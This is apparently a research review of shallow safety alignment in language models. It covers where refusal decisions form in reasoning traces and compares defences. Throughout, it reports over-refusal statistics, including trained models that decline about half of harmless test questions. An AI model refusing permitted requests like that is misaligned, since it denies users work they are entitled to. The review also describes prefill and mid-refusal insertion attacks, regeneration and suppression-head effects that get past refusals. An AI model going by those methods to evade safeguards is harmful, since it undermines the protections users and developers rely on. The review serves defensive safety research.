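Under the theory of autoregressive consistency, models tend to continue whatever they have just written, so a refusal should be reversible in the middle as well as at the start. This prediction does not follow from the idea of shallowness. Lyu and colleagues tested it by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal already under way. The insertion turned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B towards a harmful answer more than 75% of the time.

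They then compared three ways of training Llama further. The ranges cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Further training | Attack success, harm supplied at the start | Attack success, harm inserted in a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery from the start only | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Recovery from any position | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

Training a model to recover from harmful text at the start of a response only partly taught it to recover from harmful text in the middle. The third method tried 32 random positions in each refusal, picked the one where the current model most favoured the harmful continuation, and trained the model to return to the refusal from there. This training also reduced the success rate of automatically optimised prompts on 200 harmful requests from 34.5% to 2.5%.

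Ordinary chat service users can't insert text into the model's answer, so the insertion test mainly concerns open models. But the test shows that even a long, correct refusal gives no lasting protection unless the model has learned to return to refusing.

### Reaching later tokens without recovery examples

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides the best evidence that shallowness is a matter of degree. Its method changes the order of the training data, but keeps the standard DPO loss and adds no recovery examples.

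For each pair of safe and unsafe responses, they first check which one the untrained model's own answer resembles more. Pairs in which it already resembles the safe response count as easy. Training has three stages, covering the easiest third of the pairs, then the middle third, then the hardest, and gradually adds harder pairs within each stage. DPO measures progress against a fixed reference model, and here the model trained in each stage becomes the reference for the next. This change of reference may drive the result, because DPO's training signal weakens once a model has moved well away from its reference, and a new reference restores it. Consistent with this, the gap between safe and unsafe responses jumped at the start of each stage.

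Kumar and colleagues measured depth by comparing the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response before and after training. Over positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. A drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and a drop of 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less likely. So even standard DPO had a real effect well past the opening, perhaps because it trains on complete unsafe responses and directly lowers the probability of their later tokens.

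Those unsafe responses resembled the training data, so the attack results are a better guide to how much the extra depth helps. When the attack supplied the start of a harmful answer, its success rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% for Yi-1.5-9B. On plain harmful requests, the average success rate across the three models fell from 23.5% to 9.9%, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero. However, these models' original safety training had been removed first. The standard releases already refused nearly all the plain requests, which left little room for improvement.

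### Refusals lost by chance

Random sampling can make an answer's opening go wrong even if nobody tampers with it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* measured how often this happens at a temperature of 2.0, which is very high. It tested seven models on prompts they had refused when always choosing the most likely token. When the models sampled at random, they still refused these prompts 91.9% of the time on average, with a range from 84% to 98%. Across ten samples, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. A user who can regenerate an answer therefore has a fair chance of getting past such a refusal.

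The decision to refuse seems to have been in place before the model wrote anything. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether the most likely answer would be a refusal. In one model the researchers examined closely, 43% of the random samples on refused prompts departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening, and the rest refused in different words.

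The proposed fix first has the model write a few tokens without randomness. If they look like the start of a refusal, the software completes and returns that refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples as usual. This raised the share of surviving refusals to 98.3% and added only 2–4% to the typical delay on other prompts. It also preserves mistaken refusals, so it makes an early decision more consistent but no more accurate.

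### Putting an assessment before the decision

Most of this work treats shallowness as a fault to repair. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead accept that a short stretch of text determines the rest of the answer, and they try to improve the decision made there. At each turn of a conversation, their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a line that reads COMPLY or REFUSE, and then the reply.

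The training targets harmful requests that an attacker spreads over several innocent-looking messages. During reinforcement learning, the model trains on complete conversations and is rewarded only for its last turn. In one version, a simple rule gives 1 point if the decision matches the conversation's known label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. In the other, a separate classifier judges the reply, and the model has a third option, SAFE-REDIRECT. The table gives results before any change, with the three-part format alone, and after training. XSB is a test of over-refusal similar to XSTest.

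| Model and reward | Safe replies to multi-turn attacks | XSTest over-refusal, before → after | XSB over-refusal, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rule | 59.9% → 66.3% → 90.4% | 10.0% → 20.4% | 30.0% → 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, classifier | 59.9% → 60.5% → 92.9% | 10.0% → 21.6% | 30.0% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, rule | 46.1% → 71.8% → 93.4% | 7.2% → 26.4% | 15.6% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, classifier | 46.1% → 71.1% → 87.6% | 7.2% → 16.8% | 15.6% → 42.6% |

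The safety gains are large, but Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which is too mild a word for models that refuse around half of XSB's harmless questions. The four trained models also did worse than their averages on attacks written by people, giving safe replies only 58.5% to 75.2% of the time.

Removing the decision line reduced safety the most. On human-written attacks, the model without it was less safe than the original Llama, even though it still wrote an assessment. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less but increased needless refusals. The assessment seems mainly to help the model decide correctly, while the decision line makes the reply match the decision.

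Ma and colleagues also plot the KL divergence between the model before and after training. It is spread over the part of the output where the assessment would normally be, peaks near where the decision would be, and then fades. But they computed it on the original model's replies, which contain no assessment or decision, so the curve shows where in the output training had its effect, not what the model was writing there. In more convincing direct tests on 104 harmful requests, they replaced the model's decision with REFUSE or COMPLY. Forcing REFUSE made every reply safe, even from the untrained models. Forcing COMPLY made the untrained models largely unsafe, but the trained ones stayed far safer, and the behavior of the Llama trained with the rule barely changed.

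### Early decisions and final ones

That last result shows that a model can decide early whether to refuse and still reverse that decision later, though the debate about early refusal tends to conflate early decisions with final ones. The safety-trained Llama-2 decided early, but with forty tokens of a harmful answer already in place, it went on to comply more than half the time. The trained *ShallowDefend* models also commit before they reply, but they can often overrule a wrong COMPLY when writing the answer.

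Their second chance has limits. In another test, Ma and colleagues forced REFUSE and then supplied the start of a harmful reply. The untrained models lost most of their safety within a few tokens. The trained Llama lost it gradually, and the trained Qwen3 ended up little better than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues don't claim to defend against someone who can write into the model's output, but a developer who releases an open model has to plan for that and would also need recovery training.

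"Early" can also refer to more than one point in the output. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on, so it wrote a reasoning trace before the assessment and the decision line. Its decision comes before the reply but may come after a lot of reasoning, while PreSafe decides before any reasoning. The position of a written label doesn't show whether the decision formed earlier, during the trace or before it.

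Nearly all of this work tests correction in only one direction. Recovery examples teach a model to turn from harmful text to a refusal, and Ma and colleagues forced decisions only on harmful requests. But a model's tendency to continue a harmful answer also makes it continue a mistaken refusal. If the reply to the household cleaners question opens with "I apologize, but I cannot", even a base model will probably keep declining. RECAP is an exception because it also trains models to recover from mistaken refusals. A developer who wants to decide early without making every mistake permanent would need to train recovery in both directions.

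## When a reasoning model's decision to refuse actually forms

In *ShallowDefend*, the model commits to a decision in writing at the COMPLY or REFUSE line, but the outcome may have become certain well before that. Three studies of open reasoning models each put that earlier point in a different place.

| Study | Models | Method | Where the outcome seems to form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Two DeepSeek distillations, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b | Rerun the model from fixed stretches of its own trace | During the trace, sometimes in its first sentence |
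| Ri and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning, gpt-oss-20b | Predict the outcome from activations, and force early answers | Mostly before the trace or in its first fifth |
| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Ten models, including three DeepSeek distillations | Score the activations at every token | At the last tokens of the trace, in poorly aligned models |

The results conflict less than the table suggests, because the researchers measured different things on different prompts.

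### Holding the trace fixed

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a model's decision to refuse depends only on the prompt or also on which reasoning trace it writes. They used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, plus 500 more borderline ones because gpt-oss-20b refused so many of the originals. For each prompt, each model wrote five traces, then five responses from each trace. A judge model scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) without seeing the trace.

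They then compared the standard deviation of the scores across all 25 responses to a prompt with the standard deviation within each set of five that shared a trace. Suppose a model writes two traces for a prompt, and always refuses after one and always complies after the other. The standard deviation is 0.5 across the prompt, the highest possible, and 0 within each trace, so the choice of trace explains all the variation.

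| Model | Average spread, same prompt | Average spread, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The average spread of 0.045 for gpt-oss-20b would result if 9% of the prompts split evenly between refusal and compliance and the other 91% never varied. For the DeepSeek 8B model, the equivalent share of evenly split prompts is 42%.

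Fixing the trace reduced the spread by 93% in gpt-oss-20b, about half in the DeepSeek models and 38% in Qwen3-8B. Some of that reduction would occur even if traces had no effect, because a set of five responses tends to vary less than a set of 25. If a model complied at random 10% of the time, the average spread would be about 0.28 across 25 responses and 0.17 across five, a reduction of nearly 40%. So the averages are strong evidence of an effect only for gpt-oss-20b.

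The evidence for the DeepSeek models is stronger on individual prompts. For one harmful request, the 8B model's five traces led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten responses sampled from each trace agreed. That pattern is very unlikely to occur by chance, so the trace must have settled the outcome on this prompt.

A small spread is harder to interpret, because a model that reasons its way to the same conclusion every time would show no spread, even though its decision formed during the trace.

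### Sentence by sentence

To find where in the trace the outcome forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues picked 32 prompts for the DeepSeek 8B model and 32 for gpt-oss-20b on which the outcome clearly depended on the trace. The spread had to be at least 0.43 across the prompt and at most 0.03 within each trace. They cut each trace after each sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace and a response ten times from each cut. Once all ten runs end the same way, the text before the cut has effectively settled the outcome.

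In the DeepSeek model, the spread fell sharply over the first few sentences and often disappeared after the first, while in gpt-oss-20b it narrowed gradually over the whole trace.

The DeepSeek result explains how two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, and no factual difference about the request, could lead to opposite outcomes. Five other prompts showed similar splits, although some openings left the outcome uncertain, with average scores between 0.3 and 0.8. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the 7B distillation, which had a different base model but the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Both models may have inherited these associations from R1, but nobody has run the test on R1 itself.

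Distillation could also explain the contrast with gpt-oss-20b. A distilled model learns by imitating another model's traces, so it may produce text that looks like deliberation but has little effect on its decision. OpenAI instead trained gpt-oss-20b with deliberative alignment. But gpt-oss-20b is also larger, and each model was tested on its own set of requests with varying outcomes. The published examples for the DeepSeek model include plainly harmful requests, such as help with identity theft, while those for gpt-oss-20b are borderline, such as a post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal. Any model may take longer to decide on borderline requests.

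### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues looked for the decision in the models' activations instead. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and 6,750 harmless ones from collections that tend to provoke refusals. Each of four models wrote one trace and response per prompt, and four safety classifiers voted on whether the response was a refusal. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict that vote from the activations at the first token of the trace, and tested it on prompts not used in training.

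They report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant response. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Suppose three refusals score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two compliant responses score 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each refusal with each compliant response gives six pairs, and the refusal scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

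The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliant responses. A probe given only the text of the first token did little better than chance, which is unsurprising because reasoning traces tend to open with the same few words.

In a further test, the researchers trained probes at 20 points along the prompt. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. This supports the case for refusing before reasoning, because much of what the model will act on is already present when the trace begins. But the probe predicts what the model will do, including its mistakes, so a strong signal before the trace doesn't guarantee that an early refusal would be correct.

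A probe can also predict refusals accurately even if the model hasn't decided yet. If two runs share a prompt and a first token, their activations at that token are identical, so the probe gives both the same score and can only rank prompts. Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, depending on the trace it writes. A probe that separates the two groups perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.90, in the middle of the reported range. Yet on every prompt, one run in ten would still have the less likely outcome because of its trace.

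### After the first fifth of the trace

A second experiment tests how much the later part of the trace matters. For each prompt, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, as well as using it whole. From every cut they made the model give its final response immediately, eight times. If q is the share of those eight responses that are refusals, their measure of uncertainty is

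4q(1 − q).

| Refusals out of 8 | q | 4q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The measure is symmetrical, so seven refusals out of eight score the same as one. If each response were a coin flip, the average score would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight flips often split unevenly.

After 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 for all four models, and it fell further as the trace grew. An average of 0.2 could mean that the model gives the same answer about 95% of the time from every cut, or that one trace in five is completely undecided and the rest are completely settled.

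This test differs from sentence-by-sentence resampling in what the model does after each cut. Yamaguchi and colleagues let it continue reasoning, while Ri and colleagues made it answer at once. Suppose the first fifth of a trace lists dangers. If the model has to answer at that point, it may refuse eight times out of eight, for an uncertainty of 0. If it can keep reasoning, it may conclude in half the runs that the request is harmless. Uncertainty would also be 0 at both points for a trace that would produce only refusals at the 20% cut and only compliance at the end, even though the decision had reversed.

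The low scores show that models soon have a consistent provisional answer, but other evidence is needed to show that they seldom abandon it. Some comes from turning the trace off, which left the majority outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful. The text of the traces provides further evidence.

### Apparent changes of mind

Reasoning traces often seem to waver. A model may note that a request sounds dangerous, suggest an innocent purpose, then return to the danger. To find out whether such passages have any effect, Ri and colleagues took four traces for each of 500 prompts. Three other language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. The researchers counted each switch from one leaning to the other as an apparent change of mind.

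The researchers then cut the trace before and after each switch, made the model answer 100 times from each cut, and compared the refusal rates. If a trace turned towards refusal and the refusal rate rose from 40% to 90%, the switch had an effect. If the rate was 98% before and 99% after, the switch had no measurable effect.

Only 15–34% of traces contained a switch, and 71–92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters of them came when the model was already giving the same answer at least 95% of the time.

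| Model | Switches per trace | Switches with a measurable effect, per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.32 | 0.09 |

gpt-oss-20b wavered least, but its switches were the most likely to matter. About 28% of them had a measurable effect, compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B. This fits the gradual pattern in gpt-oss-20b's sentence-by-sentence results.

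The method probably slightly understates how often switches affect the response. With 100 responses on each side, a rise in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would not normally count as significant. The labels are also noisy. In a check on 436 traces, all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences, and a switch that is only a labelling error can't affect the response. When a switch did have a significant effect, it pushed the response in the direction the text implied in 87–98% of cases. These models therefore do really deliberate, in perhaps one trace in ten.

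### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, from October 2025, places the critical moment at the other end of the trace. Its probe turns the activations h at a token into a refusal score between 0 and 1:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ is the sigmoid function. If w · h + b is 2, the score is 0.88, and if it is −2, the score is 0.12.

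The researchers trained the probe only on activations at the last token of the marker that closes the trace. It classified more than 95% of new examples correctly. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and trace.

In poorly aligned models, including the 7B and 8B DeepSeek distillations, the score for harmful prompts rose gradually and stayed high for most of the trace. It then fell sharply over the final tokens, a drop the researchers call the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in better-aligned models from the same family. Models that handled harmful requests well, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

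Reasoning seems to contribute to the collapse. When the researchers cut the trace short and inserted the closing marker early, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often. PreSafe's developers saw a similar effect when they turned reasoning off in the same family of models.

The probe's high scores during the trace may mean only that the model recognises the danger, even though they seem to show an intention to refuse that the model drops at the last moment. Every refusal in the probe's training data was a response to a harmful prompt, and every other example was a response to a harmless one, so a probe could do well on that data by detecting harm and ignoring refusal. The high scores also come from positions quite unlike the one the probe was trained on.

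The collapse in the probe's scores is more trustworthy because it occurs at the position where the probe was trained. Also, if the probe detected only a harmful topic, its scores should have stayed high there, because the topic had not changed.

### The attention heads and the repair

The score drops sharply at the closing marker for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. The marker is the same text in every trace, so the difference must come from earlier in the text. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, each of which copies selected information from earlier tokens into the activations of the current token.

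To measure a head's influence, the researchers ran only that head's contribution at the cliff through the probe. A positive result means the head pushes towards refusal, and a negative result means it pushes away. Most heads had little effect, but a few, which the researchers call refusal suppression heads, pushed strongly away from refusal.

Switching off the 3% of heads that most opposed refusal reduced attack success from about 32% to below 10% for the two smaller DeepSeek models on JailbreakBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. This is causal evidence, which a probe can't provide by itself. But it doesn't show that the damage happens at the cliff, because the formula in the paper switches a head off at every token. The heads may have some or all of their effect earlier in the trace. The researchers also warn that switching off many heads can make the output collapse, and that a head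 may serve other tasks too.

They consider retraining more practical, and use the cliff to choose the examples. For each harmful prompt in a training collection, they calculate

misalignment score = highest refusal score during the trace − refusal score at the end.

A prompt that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7, while one that falls from 0.9 to 0.85 scores 0.05. Training on the first prompt should help more, since the model already detects the harm but doesn't act on it. The researchers chose the 700 highest-scoring examples from about 40,000.

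| Training examples | JailbreakBench attack success, 8B / 7B | WildJailbreak attack success, 8B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| All (about 40,000) | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples brought most of the improvement, with less loss of general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the two models lost 1.0 and 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 after training on the full dataset. The paper calls the safety results comparable, but that overstates the 7B model's result on WildJailbreak, where attacks succeeded six times as often as after full training.

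It is also unclear how much the selection matters. The main comparison has no set of 700 randomly chosen examples, and Yong and Bach needed only 50 examples of safety reasoning to restore refusals in a similar-sized model. So a small amount of almost any sensible safety training might be enough. The results also don't include over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from the models refusing more requests of all kinds.

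### How the findings fit together

Yamaguchi and colleagues and Ri and colleagues both studied Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and their findings on these models broadly agree. Outcomes on most prompts hardly vary from run to run, so activations at the start of the trace predict them well. The gradual decisions in gpt-oss-20b come from 32 prompts that the researchers chose because the outcome varied. They show how the model settles difficult cases but provide little evidence of how often such cases arise.

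The DeepSeek distillations' outcomes vary much more between runs, and a single sentence can change the outcome. For these models, the prompt seems to set the odds of a refusal, and the opening of the trace then decides many of the cases. Much of the research on refusal uses these models, but its lessons may not carry over to models with more thorough safety training.

The cliff is also compatible with early prediction. Ri and colleagues compared activations in traces that ended in refusal with those in traces that ended in compliance. At each point, they measured the gap between the two groups relative to the variation within each group. The gap was wide at the first token, narrowed through the middle and widened again at the end. The 8B DeepSeek model, which has a cliff, showed the same pattern. This is roughly what one would expect if harmful requests all look alarming in the middle of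 a trace, and the score then drops sharply only for the ones the model is about to answer. The cliff doesn't explain why the gap is already wide at the start.

Findings about where the drop occurs are harder to reconcile. In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues placed it at the first token of the trace in the same 7B and 8B distillations. They measured it with refusal directions from ordinary chat models in the same families, so the two signals may not move together. Both drops could be real. The signal might fall when the model starts its trace, recover as the model discusses the request, and fall again at the end, but nobody has tracked both measures through the same traces.

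The early drop can't determine the outcome by itself. Yang and colleagues found that the final layers strongly favoured an agreeable opening word such as "Okay" whether the model went on to refuse or comply. But when they forced the trace to begin with the word "Safety", attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B model. Like the resampling results, this is evidence that the opening influences the outcome.

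The decision to refuse also seems to depend on both the activations and the written trace. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered each separately in the 8B distillation and found that neither fully controlled whether the model refused. There may therefore be no single token at which the decision forms, at least in this model.

When a request is clear, the outcome is usually predictable before the trace, so a developer who has the model refuse at that point would change few decisions and save the compute used for reasoning. But refusing a contested request that early would cut off reasoning that might have changed the result. None of these timing measurements cover whether the changed result would have been right.

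### Recognising danger without refusing

These findings make more sense if recognising danger and deciding to refuse are separate steps. The models in *Self-Jailbreaking* could recognise harmful requests when asked, yet complied with most of them. The high plateau before the refusal cliff may reflect the same thing inside the model, which recognises the danger but never goes on to refuse.

The medical study by Hauke and colleagues separates the two steps most directly. Its harmful requests were overtly unsafe, such as asking the model to fabricate trial data or withhold information from patients. In the study's translations of Gemma-3-27B's activations, concern appeared while the model was processing the request, whether it later refused or answered, and explicit refusal mostly appeared afterward.

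While Gemma was reading a request, signs of refusal were not significantly more common for requests it later refused than for those it answered. When it refused, these signs were concentrated near the start of the answer. In the six cases where it complied with a harmful request, signs of concern continued into the answer, but a refusal never formed.

Hauke and colleagues conclude that the model probably commits to refusing while it writes, but their method shows only when a refusal becomes visible in the translations. Gemma always chose its most likely next token, so in that sense the prompt had fixed the answer before Gemma wrote a word. A trained probe might have found an earlier sign of refusal, as the one used by Ri and colleagues did in other models. Gemma also wrote no reasoning trace, so the study can't show when recognition turns into refusal in a model that writes one.

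A monitor that detects concern while the model is reading could warn a provider before any harmful text exists, and it would catch requests that the model is about to answer. But it would detect a sensitive subject rather than a decision to refuse. None of the study's 20 harmless questions set it off, but Hauke and colleagues expect such a monitor to flag too many harmless medical questions on sensitive subjects.

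## Whether reasoning before deciding reduces errors in both directions

A decision that forms late in the trace isn't necessarily better than an early one. Reasoning may help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may only make the model refuse more or fewer requests of both kinds. The case for letting a model reason first depends largely on which of these happens.

### Better judgement or a different threshold

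Imagine that a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with no gain in judgement. Judgement improves only if the scores of the two groups move further apart. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the groups is

d = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

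where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve: 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones has a d of about 1. So does a model that refuses 50% and 16%, which means that the two models differ only in their thresholds. Real models may not fit these curves, so small differences in d mean little.

### Turning reasoning on and off

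Ri and colleagues applied a stricter standard by asking whether reasoning lowers both error rates at once. They gave four open models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals. Each model answered every prompt 32 times with its reasoning trace and 32 times without, and the researchers labeled each set of 32 responses as a refusal or compliance by majority.

Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label. Where labels changed, no model improved on both error rates. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests when they reasoned, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. A more lenient count that credited any shift in the right direction gave much the same result, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception. Making the models reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

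This standard can miss a real gain. Suppose reasoning raises a model's attack success rate from 16% to 20% but lowers its over-refusal rate from 50% to 30%. The model fails the test because one error rate rose, even though d, which measures how well it separates harmful from harmless requests, rises from about 1.0 to 1.4. The comparison also takes models that were trained to reason and tests them without reasoning. A model trained to decide immediately might do better.

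All four models are open and have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, which Ri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. There is little evidence on larger models, and it is mixed. Li and colleagues found that switching reasoning on or off changed non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points, or three of their 200 prompts, in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. All 200 prompts were harmful, so the test didn't measure over-refusal. Extended thinking more than halved Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals of harmless requests that came with elaborate justifications. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's figures, reports the opposite effect in Claude Opus 4.5, though that model refused only 0.23% of harmless requests overall.

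### Nine attempts to make models reason about safety

Ordinary reasoning may do little for safety because models seldom use it to think about safety. Ri and colleagues therefore tested nine defences, most of them designed to make models reason about safety.

| Defence | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SafePath | Start of the trace | Inserts "Let's think about safety first" |
| PSR | Every 32 tokens of the trace | Asks the model whether its text is harmful, and discards the last 32 tokens if the answer is yes |
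| SafeRemind | Where the model suddenly becomes sure of its next words | Inserts a reminder to consider harm |
| STAR-1 | Training | Fine-tunes on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies |
| SafeKey | Training | Extends STAR-1 with extra objectives for the sentence that turns a trace towards a safe response |
| R1-ACT | Training | Fine-tunes on 959 traces that identify a request as harmful and refuse early |
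| ThinkSafe | Training | Fine-tunes on refusals and answers that the model wrote itself |
| RAPO | Training | Rewards safety analysis whose length and detail match the risk |
| STAIR | Training | Fine-tunes on structured safety reasoning, then searches for better and worse responses and trains on the pairs with DPO |

SafeRemind looks for the moment when a decision locks in. It tracks entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

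H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v), summed over possible tokens v.

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. The software inserts the reminder when entropy falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its recent average, up to three times per prompt. PSR also allows up to four rounds of reflection, while SafePath intervenes only once.

### What the defences changed

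The table gives the attack success rate and over-refusal rate for three of the four models. The d values in brackets are calculated here from the published rates.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% (0.43) | 47.3% / 38.5% (0.36) | 26.5% / 44.9% (0.76) |
| SafePath | 68.2% / 13.5% (0.63) | 31.9% / 71.9% (−0.11) | 22.5% / 48.8% (0.79) |
| PSR | 86.9% / 6.1% (0.42) | 32.7% / 70.6% (−0.09) | 29.8% / 42.7% (0.71) |
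| SafeRemind | 80.8% / 11.0% (0.36) | 33.3% / 70.4% (−0.10) | 21.3% / 49.2% (0.82) |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% (0.34) | 35.8% / 45.3% (0.48) | 71.7% / 14.8% (0.47) |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% (0.42) | 52.7% / 33.5% (0.36) | 71.0% / 19.4% (0.31) |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% (0.13) | 53.5% / 39.2% (0.19) | 54.6% / 46.7% (−0.03) |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% (0.63) | 40.8% / 40.8% (0.47) | 18.8% / 52.3% (0.83) |
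| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% (0.78) | 55.4% / 53.4% (−0.22) | 44.0% / 67.5% (−0.30) |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% (0.02) | 47.5% / 38.8% (0.35) | 26.4% / 68.6% (0.15) |

No defence lowered both attack success and over-refusal on any model. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, the three defences that work without training cut attack success from 70.6% to between 30.7% and 38.0%, but over-refusal rose from 21.2% to between 43.5% and 49.1%.

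After ThinkSafe training, Qwen3-8B refused about 69% of harmful prompts, up from about 13%, and about 45% of harmless ones, up from 6%. If training had only lowered the threshold for refusing, the same increase on harmful prompts would have raised refusals of harmless ones to about 53%. So the model seems to have become slightly better at telling the two apart, but most of the change came from refusing more readily. ThinkSafe is the only one of the nine that raised d on all three models in the table, by between 0.07 and 0.20.

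Other defences made models worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. After STAIR training, Qwen3-8B refused 46.2% of harmful prompts and 45.3% of harmless ones, so its refusals hardly depended on whether the prompt was harmful. With SafePath, Phi-4-Reasoning refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. R1-ACT trains only on harmful instructions, so the model isn't trained to recognise harmless ones.

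Some of the failures may come from applying a method to an unfamiliar model. RAPO produced the largest gain on Qwen3-8B and did even better on Olmo, where attack success fell from 70.6% to 17.7% and over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.9%, raising d from 0.26 to 0.93. On Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b, it made both error rates worse. Ri and colleagues had to adapt RAPO's method of inserting safety reasoning for these two models, because gpt-oss-20b formats its trace differently and Phi-4-Reasoning sometimes fails to mark where its trace ends. STAR-1 and SafeKey made gpt-oss-20b comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests. Fine-tuning on another model's traces may have weakened OpenAI's safety training, as even harmless fine-tuning weakened Llama-2's in the work on shallow alignment.

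### Why the methods' own results look better

ThinkSafe looks far more successful in the paper that introduced it. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 38.35% to 7.35%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 0.40% to 1.20%, or from one to three of the 250 harmless questions. On the 7B DeepSeek distillation, both error rates fell, though the model refused only two fewer harmless questions.

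Much of the gap in attack success exists before any training. Ri and colleagues measured an 85.7% attack success rate for the untrained Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak, more than twice the figure Lee and colleagues report for the same model. The main reason is probably that the two groups judged responses differently. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which checks whether a response is harmful. Ri and colleagues used four classifiers to check whether it is a refusal, so a vague or harmless reply to a disguised request counts as a successful attack. Ri and colleagues' figures therefore overstate how often the models gave dangerous responses, though Llama Guard 3 may miss some harm.

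The gap in over-refusal comes mostly from the prompts. The two teams' results for the untrained model on XSTest are close, at 0.40% and 1.1%. But Ri and colleagues left XSTest out of their main comparison and used harder sets, including one chosen because models tend to refuse its questions. The untrained gpt-oss-20b refused 58.1% of that set and 7.9% of XSTest. A large rise in over-refusal may not show up on an easy test, which is also a weakness of PreSafe's test on everyday instructions.

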